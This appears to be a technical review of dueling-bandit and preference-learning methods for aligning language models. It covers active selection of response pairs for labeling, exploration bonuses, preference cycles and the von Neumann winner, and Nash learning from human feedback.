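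If we treat every possible policy as an option, the regret of the earlier algorithms grows at least in proportion to the number of policies. Ten contexts and three options already give 3^10 = 59,049 policies. Dudík and colleagues found methods whose regret depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 11 in this example. They also defined the von Neumann winner, a best policy that exists even when preferences form cycles.

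Another way to handle many options is to describe each one by d numerical features, so that comparing two options also provides evidence about similar ones. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave an algorithm for this setting with regret of order √(dT log K). Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 41%. The bound grows with √T, much faster than log T, but the average regret per comparison still falls, to a tenth as much with 100 times as many comparisons. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extended Thompson sampling to this setting, with regret of order d√T.

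This theory fits well when a company has several language models and wants to route each user's query to the one that will handle it best. There are only a few options, they stay the same from one query to the next, and the algorithm can try each of them many times. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025), the context is the query, the options are the models, and the user compares two models' answers. The score to be maximised can include cost and speed as well as user satisfaction.

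### Prompts as contexts, responses as options

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model on preferences as a dueling bandit problem, in which the prompt is the context, the possible responses are the options, and a person's choice between two responses is the duel. The Bradley–Terry model gives the win probabilities, and regret measures how far the two responses fall short of the best possible response to that prompt.

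Whether regret is the right thing to minimise depends on who is comparing the responses. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers, both should be good, because the user came for help. A paid annotator loses nothing by reading a bad answer, so a developer who pays for labels wants the best final model from the fewest comparisons, however poor the responses are along the way. That developer pays 25 times as much to settle the 52–48 match as the 60–40 match, even though the regret is only five times as large.

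Liu, Chen and colleagues use Thompson sampling to choose the first response for both users and annotators. For users, they choose the second response the same way, so that both are likely to be good. For annotators, they choose the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. This is a form of active selection, which means choosing pairs by how much the model is expected to learn from their labels. Whether it saves labels in practice has to be tested in experiments on language models.

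The biggest difficulty in applying the theory is the number of options. Interleaved Filter compares its champion with every rival, but a prompt has too many possible responses for any algorithm to do that. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead sample a limited set of candidate responses from the current policy and choose the pair from those. This limits the algorithm to finding responses that the policy already produces fairly often.

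Yue and Joachims faced a milder version of this problem in 2009. Their ranking functions had 367 adjustable weights, so there were infinitely many to choose from. Their algorithm compares the current function with a slightly altered copy and moves towards the copy if it wins. Training a language model on its own outputs is more like this than like picking from a list, but their guarantee of low regret relies on a smooth quality function with a single peak. Nobody has shown that the quality of a language model's responses behaves like that.

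A developer also rarely compares the same two responses more than once, so the algorithm usually can't calculate a margin of error from win counts. It needs another way to measure the uncertainty in the reward model's scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues train several reward models on the same labels and use the disagreement between them as the measure. This is only an approximation, since all the models may be wrong in the same way.

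A reward model also learns very little from some pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 5 means the better response wins 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 8 means it wins 99.97% of the time. The annotator will almost certainly make the same choice either way, so the label provides almost no evidence about which gap is correct. Gaps of 0 and 3 predict win rates of 50% and 95%, which a few labels are enough to distinguish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this problem saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Many earlier regret bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible gap and is about 22,000 when that gap is 10.

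To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues first pick the response with the highest score under the reward function that best fits the labels so far. They then choose an opponent that also has a high estimated score, but whose score gap from the first response varies across other plausible reward functions. They prove that the exponential factor then affects only a part of the regret that becomes negligible over a long run. Their proof covers very general reward functions, but assumes a finite list of responses that the algorithm can search.

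Most dueling-bandit algorithms also choose each pair after seeing the result of the previous one, whereas developers usually buy labels in batches. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) analyzes how much worse the algorithms perform when they must choose pairs in batches. Its simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair of options the same number of times in each batch, then drops the options that have clearly lost. Each batch makes more comparisons per pair than the last, so the algorithm removes the worst options after few comparisons and uses most of its comparisons on options that are hard to tell apart.

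With B batches, the regret bound contains the factor T^(1/B). For a million comparisons, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six, and less than 3 with fourteen. About log T batches are therefore nearly as good as updating after every result. Relative upper confidence bound can't simply be run in batches, because its choice of challenger changes too often. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), by the same researchers, presents a replacement that needs only a Condorcet winner. In about log T batches, it nearly matches the regret of the best one-at-a-time methods known when the work began.

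By this standard, the 14 batches in which Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would be about enough, since the natural logarithm of 1.4 million is about 14. However, the theorem assumes that the options stay the same from batch to batch, but Meta's later batches compared responses that earlier versions of the model might never have produced.

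## Do dueling-bandit methods reduce the number of labels a language model needs?

Dueling-bandit methods can reduce the number of labels a language model needs, at least when another model supplies the labels. The largest published reduction is tenfold, but part of it comes from updating the policy more often rather than choosing better pairs. Some selection rules do no better than picking pairs at random. Comparing several methods fairly takes hundreds of thousands of labels, so all the experiments below used a reward model or a language model instead of people to label the pairs.

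### Asking where the reward models disagree

In most of these methods, the policy generates a set of candidate responses to each prompt, often 16 or 20. An ensemble of reward models, all trained on the same labels, scores every response. The algorithm then selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble and sends it to be labeled.

Disagreement isn't the same thing as a close contest. Suppose an ensemble has four members, and each estimates the chance that the first response in a pair will win:

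| Pair | The four estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 49%, 50%, 50%, 51% | 50% |
| C and D | 10%, 35%, 65%, 90% | 50% |
| E and F | 97%, 98%, 98%, 99% | 98% |

A single reward model might give 50% for both of the first two pairs. The ensemble shows that A and B are about equally good, so another label would be about equally likely to favor either one. For C and D, the members give different predictions that can't all be right, and a label would help show which are wrong.

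The members disagree because each starts from different random weights, and training penalises moving far from them. Labels make the members' predictions more similar on outputs like those already compared, but elsewhere their original differences remain. To save computation, the members are usually small networks on top of one shared language model, which processes each response only once. However, if the shared model doesn't represent some aspect of quality, the members can't disagree about it.

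### Serving users and learning from paid labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues built this method into an algorithm called SEA, for "sample-efficient alignment", and in 2024 ran what they describe as the first fully online test of it. SEA updates both the language model and a reward model after every batch of labels. Earlier experiments had updated the language model only a few times, or had trained only a reward model.

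In the test, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts. For each post, SEA generated 20 summaries and scored them with an ensemble of 20 members. It then chose two summaries using the rule for paid annotators described earlier. It chose the first by Thompson sampling, which here means taking the summary that a randomly chosen member scored highest, and the second by uncertainty. A reward model with 8 billion parameters then chose the better of the two.

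SEA reached a given win rate with between a fifth and half as many labels as online DPO trained on random pairs from the current policy. It also finished with the highest win rate at all three model sizes. Part of the reduction in labels comes from SEA's ensemble, which labels about 30% of the pairs itself after the first 1,000 labels. The policy trains on those pairs too. A version trained only on the simulated annotator's labels still beat online DPO on random pairs, but by less. SEA's advantage was much larger with the DPO loss than with the IPO loss.

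The same experiments tested whether the best way to choose pairs depends on whether the developer is serving users or paying annotators. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared SEA's usual mixed rule with choosing both summaries by Thompson sampling and with choosing the most uncertain pair regardless of quality. Thompson sampling for both gave the best summaries during training but improved the policy most slowly, probably because the policy learns little from two similarly good summaries. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst summaries but improved the policy faster, and SEA's mixed rule improved it fastest.

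### A tenfold saving on a larger model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the tenfold saving. The experiments started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. A reward model simulated the human annotators. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had been trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and drew a winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the labels were noisy, as people's are.

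Training proceeds in rounds of 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and an ensemble of 100 members estimates the outcome of every pair. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to a shared estimate of the score. One network is random and fixed, and the other is trained on the labels. The trained network learns to cancel the random one where there are many labels, but the random part remains where there are few, so the members' estimates differ more there.

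The algorithm selects for labeling the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The labels train only the reward model, which then trains the policy with a variant of REINFORCE. The signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives the first response a 73% chance, its signal is +0.23 and the second response's is −0.23. In each round the policy trains on 256 pairs, although only 64 of them have labels, because the reward model can score pairs without labels.

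Online training of this kind usually improves the policy for a while, but then its performance collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every signal. A nudge of 0.02 would turn +0.23 and −0.23 into +0.25 and −0.21. They don't explain why it works. One plausible reason is that without the nudge the two signals sum to zero, so the policy can widen the gap between the responses by making both less likely, as in DPO. The nudge slightly favours responses the policy already produces. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but both gave lower win rates.

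The full method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The offline method collected all its pairs from the initial model, fitted a reward model once and then trained the policy against it.

### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs?

The tenfold figure combines the effects of online updating and active selection. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues ran two intermediate methods. One collected pairs from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 labels. The other updated both models after every 64 labels but chose its pairs at random. Both did much better than offline training, and active selection improved on both.

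They plot all four methods' win rates but don't say how many labels active selection saves over online updating alone. Active selection must account for only part of the total saving, since Tang and colleagues had already found that fresh outputs help without it. SEA's two- to fivefold saving is a better guide to the effect of selection, because SEA was compared with another online method.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. For each method, the researchers fitted the curve

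win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Offline training had at most 200,000 labels, so the projection extends its curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated saving when it is extrapolated this far. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, which would require the simulated annotator to be certain of its choice on every prompt.

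The measured saving is much better supported, but it also depends on the simulator, which both supplied the labels and scored the final policies. The experiment shows that the policy quickly learned one model's preferences, but real annotators differ in taste and make mistakes that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe.

### When random pairs do as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached a very different conclusion. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, and compared active selection with random pairs from the current policy. Both methods had the same number of labels, about 10,000 per run. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, and several different models acted as judges. These are some of the win rates against the model before DPO:

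| Task and model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Active selection had no consistent advantage, and with the GPT-5 judges it was usually worse.

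The last row is an exception. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness, some runs on random pairs collapsed. Under the Beaver judge, accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs but barely changed with active selection. The weakest judge, a small reward model called DeBERTa, gave a similar result. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training even if it doesn't save labels.

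The evidence for that is weak. Each average covers three runs, so one collapsed run can account for most of the difference. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method when Skywork was the judge. With Llama-3.2-3B and the DeBERTa judge, active selection was the method that collapsed.

Active selection was also slow. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The difference matters if an AI judge provides the labels cheaply. If people provide them, a real saving in labels would justify three extra minutes of computing per cycle, so the lack of a saving is the more serious problem.

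### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the two experiments chose pairs in nearly opposite ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one rule, a version of a 2024 method called active preference learning (APL). APL first picks the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' scores, as implied by the policy under DPO. When that gap is large, the policy already predicts the winner with near certainty, so a label that agrees with the prediction barely changes the policy.

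Such pairs are useful only when the policy is confidently wrong. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *ActiveDPO* that this happens mostly at the start of training, and that later the policy is usually right about the pairs with the largest gaps. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, APL did well in the first round but badly afterwards, ending up worse than random selection. In the tests of SEA, APL also became less useful as model size increased, saving many labels at 1 billion parameters and almost none at 6.9 billion.

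ActiveDPO measures uncertainty without an ensemble. For each response, it computes the gradient of the policy's implied score, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that score. It subtracts one response's gradient from the other's and compares the result with the differences for pairs that already have labels. It prioritizes pairs that would change the weights in a new direction. To make the computation practical, it compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also rescales the gradients to the same magnitude, since it would otherwise tend to favor short responses.

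ActiveDPO beat random selection, APL and one other method on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, in tests where a reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. But Lin and colleagues note that the choice of method tends to matter less for larger models.

Large gaps can still be useful if something other than the policy measures them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open models, used an ensemble to choose one pair per prompt, and had a language model label the pairs. It then used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

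| How the pairs were chosen | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable best against probable worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The standard dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling found two good responses, as it was designed to, but a pair of good responses gives DPO little to learn from. Pairing a probable best response with a probable worst one worked much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, it beat random selection with 60,000 labels.

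The last row complicates the case for label-saving methods, because the best DPO result used no labels. It treated the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, a reward model trained on these pairs performed poorly, and the pairs' advantage shrank considerably when IPO replaced DPO.

Researchers also disagree about whether near-ties are the best pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats pairs with nearly equal scores as the most informative, and proves a limit on how many labels its method needs. This makes sense for a reward model under the Bradley–Terry model, where a label gives the most information about the gap between two scores when that gap is close to zero. For DPO, the results from *ActiveUltraFeedback* suggest that pairs with larger gaps are more useful. A developer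 therefore has to know whether the labels will be used for a reward model or for DPO before choosing which pairs to label.

The separate reward model probably also explains some of the difference between the two main experiments. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without one and couldn't get competitive results. Their reward model applies what it learns from each label to many unlabelled responses, while in *Random Is Hard to Beat* each label trains the policy on only one pair. The number of labels may also matter. The saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* grew with more labels, and 10,000 may be too few for much of it to appear.

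A more recent experiment suggests that active selection can help even when both methods being compared use online DPO. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label. Each of the ensemble's 20 members votes for one of 20 responses. If the votes are split, a simulated annotator labels a pair of responses, and if they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair.

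In three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 81,800 outside labels in total, compared with 135,900 for SEA and 192,000 for online DPO on random pairs. For most of training, it also had a higher win rate than either when given the same number of labels. Sending the same share of prompts to the annotator at random gave worse results, so the choice of prompts mattered. AERO took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, so each extra GPU-hour saved roughly 1,200 labels, which is well worth it if people are doing the labelling.

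Outside judges found less of a difference. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% on AlpacaEval, a test with an AI judge, after training with AERO, and 40.5% after training with online DPO. On Arena-Hard, after an adjustment for style, it scored 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with online DPO and 17.0% before either. The Arena-Hard scores don't clearly distinguish the trained models from the starting model, so they can't show which training method was better, but they do suggest that the gains were narrow.

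### Rewarding the policy for trying something new

Choosing among candidates can't help if the policy never writes the response that people would like best. If it writes that kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 candidates will include one only 1.6% of the time. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy produces unfamiliar responses more often.

XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by adding one term to the DPO loss:

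loss = DPO loss + α · log π(ỹ|x)

Here ỹ is a response from the reference model and α sets the strength of the bonus. Because training reduces the loss, the new term makes the reference model's typical responses less likely and others more likely. If those others are bad, training on new labels makes them less likely again. The bonus in effect acts as an optimistic estimate of the quality of responses that nobody has judged.

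Singhal and colleagues describe later methods that use the same idea in different ways. VPO (2025) makes the reward estimates optimistic by favouring those under which some policy could earn a high reward. COPO (2025) estimates how often training has already produced similar responses and gives a larger bonus to rarer ones.

The theorem behind XPO guarantees that XPO gets close to the best policy without a huge number of labels, even if the initial model rarely writes the best responses. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Nobody can check the last two assumptions for a large language model.

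In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2025) prove a related guarantee for an algorithm that chooses the prompts as well as the responses. The bound on its shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly with 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The algorithm learns by comparing a promising response with one drawn uniformly at random. For a language model, the random response would be a meaningless string of tokens, and any sensible response would beat it. The researchers therefore changed the method for language models, and the theorem doesn't cover the new version.

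These guarantees also limit only how badly a method can do, so they don't show that it needs fewer labels than random pairs on any particular model. The experiments so far are mixed. In the tests of SEA, XPO helped slightly at 1 billion parameters but fell behind ordinary online DPO at the larger sizes. It did better when GPT-4o-mini provided the labels. In the AlpacaEval comparison at 8 billion parameters, an adapted version of COPO scored 38.9%, below online DPO's 40.5%. A fine-tuned model's responses may already be good enough that pushing it away from them does more harm than good.

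### Use in real products

There is little public evidence about whether companies choose pairs this way. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to choose between, which Liu, Chen and colleagues cite as an example of exploration. But the user can't tell how the system picked the answers or whether it estimated uncertainty. Meta's methods for getting varied pairs for Llama 2 didn't need an estimate of uncertainty.

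Google DeepMind is interested in these methods, and the prompts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* came from an internal collection that the company routinely uses for post-training. But the paper describes a simulation, and it leaves longer conversations and AI agents to future work.

A large developer could probably afford a test with real annotators. Comparing active selection with random on-policy pairs, using 20,000 labels for each, would take 40,000 labels, less than 3% of the number Meta collected for Llama 2.

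## What should a model aim for when preferences conflict or form cycles?

The training methods described so far mostly assume that the possible outputs for a prompt can be ranked from worst to best. A group's preferences may not produce such a ranking, even if each person's do.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same question.

| Annotator | First choice | Second | Third |
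|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks three outputs A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B, then the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses this example, but the problem dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

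No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's (*REBEL*, 2024). A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for each pair would give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every comparison, although the actual majority in each is 67%.

One person can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features. Suppose A is the shortest answer and C is the longest and most accurate. Someone who sees little difference in accuracy between A and B, or between B and C, picks the shorter answer both times. The difference in accuracy between A and C is obvious, so they pick C.

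### How often cycles occur

Ordinary preference datasets are poorly suited to detecting cycles. Finding a cycle among three outputs takes repeated comparisons of all three pairs, and most outputs appear in only one comparison. The best measurements come from small, fixed sets of options, such as the models on a voting site.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed about 15,000 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of models. It split the models' win rates, as log odds, into a part that a set of scores can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of producing 4.2% or more. So the cycles are probably real but small. The excess over noise was largest for coding prompts. The votes come from many prompts and many voters, and pooling them can create cycles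 between models even if no single prompt has one.

The evidence of cycles also varies with the source of the votes. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) collected comparisons from people using real apps, and a similar analysis found less evidence of cycles in those comparisons than in Chatbot Arena's votes.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles within individual people's choices, using a graphic-design dataset called *TASTE* (unrelated to the test of research proposals with the same name). Ten professional designers compared images from four generators, two at a time, on several criteria. Their choices gave 3,600 rankings with no cycles. This may partly reflect the procedure, since designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled. The majority choices of each five-designer panel formed cycles no more often than they would if the rankings were random, so the panels didn't seem to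 contain factions with opposing tastes.

Reported rates of cycles are much higher for AI judges. In *Close and Sort* (2026), ten judges compared groups of seven language models of similar strength on blocks of questions, and between 29.5% and 40% of the resulting sets of comparisons contained a cycle. But if every comparison were a coin toss, more than 99% of the sets would contain one, so moderate noise in comparisons of closely matched models could explain the result.

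Theory can make cycles look more common than they are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if every person's ranking is random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real rankings aren't random, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. A cycle among three bad answers is also harmless if everyone prefers a fourth.

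The evidence doesn't show that cycles are absent either. Most statistical tests assume that preferences have an order and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that such a test may find nothing because there is too little data. Toyoda's test starts by assuming that preferences have no such order, so a positive result is evidence that they do. Its simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair, far more than any preference dataset has for individual outputs.

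### Three definitions of the best option

When preferences form a cycle, "best" can mean several things. There may be no Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the others. The von Neumann winner, which Dudík and colleagues introduced to dueling bandits, wins at least half its comparisons on average against any rival. It is usually a mixture, which picks among several options at random with fixed probabilities.

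Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

There is no Condorcet winner, since every option loses to another. A is the Borda winner because of its large margin over B.

To find the von Neumann winner, consider how a mixture does against A. Each time it plays B, its chance of winning is 30 points below even, and each time it plays C, its chance is 10 points above even. To break even, it must play C three times as often as B. The same reasoning against B shows that it must play C three times as often as A. The weights are therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, and this mixture ties with every option:

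| Opponent | Mixture's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Such a mixture always exists. Choosing an option to beat an unknown rival is a game in which both players have the same choices and one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a mixture that guarantees at least an even result. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone.

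A Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair ranks the options in the same order as their average win rates, so here it puts A first. It predicts that A beats B 63% of the time, A beats C 57% of the time and C beats B 57% of the time, but the last two predictions pick the wrong winner. A policy that maximised the model's scores would always produce A, even though people prefer C to A 60% of the time.

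The Borda winner also depends on which options are compared. If we add three copies of C, each of which ties with the original, A's average win rate falls to 48%, every version of C stays at 50%, and B rises from last place to first with 52%, though nobody's preferences have changed. In the von Neumann winner, C and its copies share the weight of 0.6 that C had alone. This problem can arise in practice because language models often produce several near-copies of the same answer.

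Even when there is no cycle, scores can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first, meaning the option that beats every other one head to head. In an example from Xing, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B beats C so often. That win rate may be high only because the difference between B and C is easy to notice.

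The von Neumann winner tends to include only a few options, though it could in principle be a mixture of hundreds. Dudík and colleagues used simulated clicks to compute it for more than a million sets of search-ranking functions. The vast majority of the winners consisted of either one or three ranking functions, and none had more than five.

### Nash learning: training against a rival policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language models. It replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. Because the preference model doesn't have to score each output separately, it can represent cycles.

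The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest rival π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the average predicted win rate of π over π′ when each policy generates an output for the same prompt. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Both players use the same policy, the von Neumann winner among all possible policies.

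Munos and colleagues also apply a KL penalty to both players. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty ensures there is only one equilibrium. Without it, two equally good answers could appear in any proportion.

Self-play, in which the policy trains against itself or its earlier versions, is a natural way to look for the equilibrium. But a policy that always trains to beat its latest version can end up cycling. In the example above, the best reply to a policy that always produces A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Fictitious play, a classic remedy, finds the best reply to the average of all past policies. That average converges to the equilibrium, but storing and running every past version of a large language model would take a lot of memory and compute.

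Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, builds the policy's opponent from only two models, the current policy and the reference model, by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. At each step, the policy and the opponent each write an output, and the preference model compares them. The reward is the predicted chance that the policy's output wins, minus one half and the KL penalty. A policy-gradient update then raises or lowers the probability of the policy's output according to this reward.

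In an idealised version of the algorithm, the current policy provably approaches the equilibrium, so past versions don't need to be averaged. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves this bound, but making the penalty ten times weaker makes it 100 times larger.

Some existing methods already approximate a Nash equilibrium. Munos and colleagues note that IPO does so when it trains on fresh outputs from the current policy, as it did in Tang and colleagues' online experiments.

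### Results and costs

The choice of opponent during training mattered a lot when Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained mostly against the current policy, with a weight of 12.5% on the reference model, and beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play beat the reward-model policy only 48.9% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model did so 94.3% of the time, but beat the reward-model policy just 14.8% of the time.

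This isn't good evidence that Nash learning is better than using a reward model. The two methods learned from different models of human preferences, and the researchers didn't tune the settings for each method. They also say the experiment wasn't meant to show which is better.

Preference models also take a lot of computation, since they have to compare outputs pair by pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids this by giving each output a list of numbers, or vector, and combining two vectors to predict the winner. In the simplest case, each output is a point on a circle and beats the outputs up to half a turn ahead of it. Three points spaced evenly round the circle form a cycle, with each beating the next about 70% of the time. The researchers tested this on cycles they had constructed from ratings on several criteria, so their results show that the model can learn cycles but don't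 show that people's choices contain them.

But no fourth point on that circle can beat all three, so a model with only this circle can't represent an answer that is simply better than the rest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a more general version of this limitation. Their own model adds an ordinary score to the vector:

log odds that i beats j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

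The score r represents the overall order, and the cyclic term, which changes sign when i and j swap places, represents the part of the preferences that the scores don't capture. The self-play method relies mainly on the scores at first and gradually brings in the cyclic term.

On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, adding the cyclic term to a 2-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 1.23 percentage points. A policy trained with the full method reached win rates of 44.75% on AlpacaEval and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, ahead of an earlier self-play method. The full method also changed the training schedule, so the gain in win rate can't be attributed to the cyclic term alone.

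*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a game in which one policy answers first and a second policy sees that answer before replying. When preferences form a cycle, the second policy can always reply with an answer people prefer to the first, which could be useful if a product lets users ask for another answer.

### When groups of people want different things

People's preferences can conflict without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer to some question and 40% always prefer a long one. The reward model learns to score the short answer 0.41 higher, which correctly predicts a 60% win rate. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that produces each answer half the time, the best policy gives the short answer 98% of the time.

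The average also doesn't show how users disagree. The pooled labels would favor the short answer 60% of the time if 60% of users strongly preferred it, but also if every user were nearly indifferent and picked it 60% of the time. In the first case, 40% of users would nearly always get the answer they didn't want, whereas in the second the policy's choice would hardly matter to anyone. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such groups, and that people would have to rank at least three responses to reveal them.

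Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning respects diverse preferences better than maximising a reward does. In their example, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A policy that maximises reward gives the same answer every time, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which answer that is. The Nash policy still gives each answer about a third of the time. However, this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. The three answers have almost equal rewards, so with the penalty the reward-trained policy would also keep giving all three.

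Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities in general. If 51% of people prefer A to B, then A is the Condorcet winner, and without a penalty the Nash policy always produces A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a model should return whatever a majority prefers. That is reasonable when the whole group has to share one choice, but a chatbot can give different people different answers.

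One remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each output. If everyone scores one answer at 1, while half of people score another at 3 and half at −1, both answers average 1, but a cautious developer may prefer the first. A wide distribution can be hard to interpret, though, because it may reflect real disagreement or just a shortage of labels.

Another remedy is to model the annotators. According to Liu and colleagues, a common method multiplies the score gap by a number for each annotator's reliability. With a gap of 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the higher-scoring output 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. This helps with careless annotators, but as long as the number is positive, the method assumes that everyone tends to favour the same output, so it treats differences in taste as unreliability. Personalised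 reward models use information about the annotator to change which features of an output raise its score.

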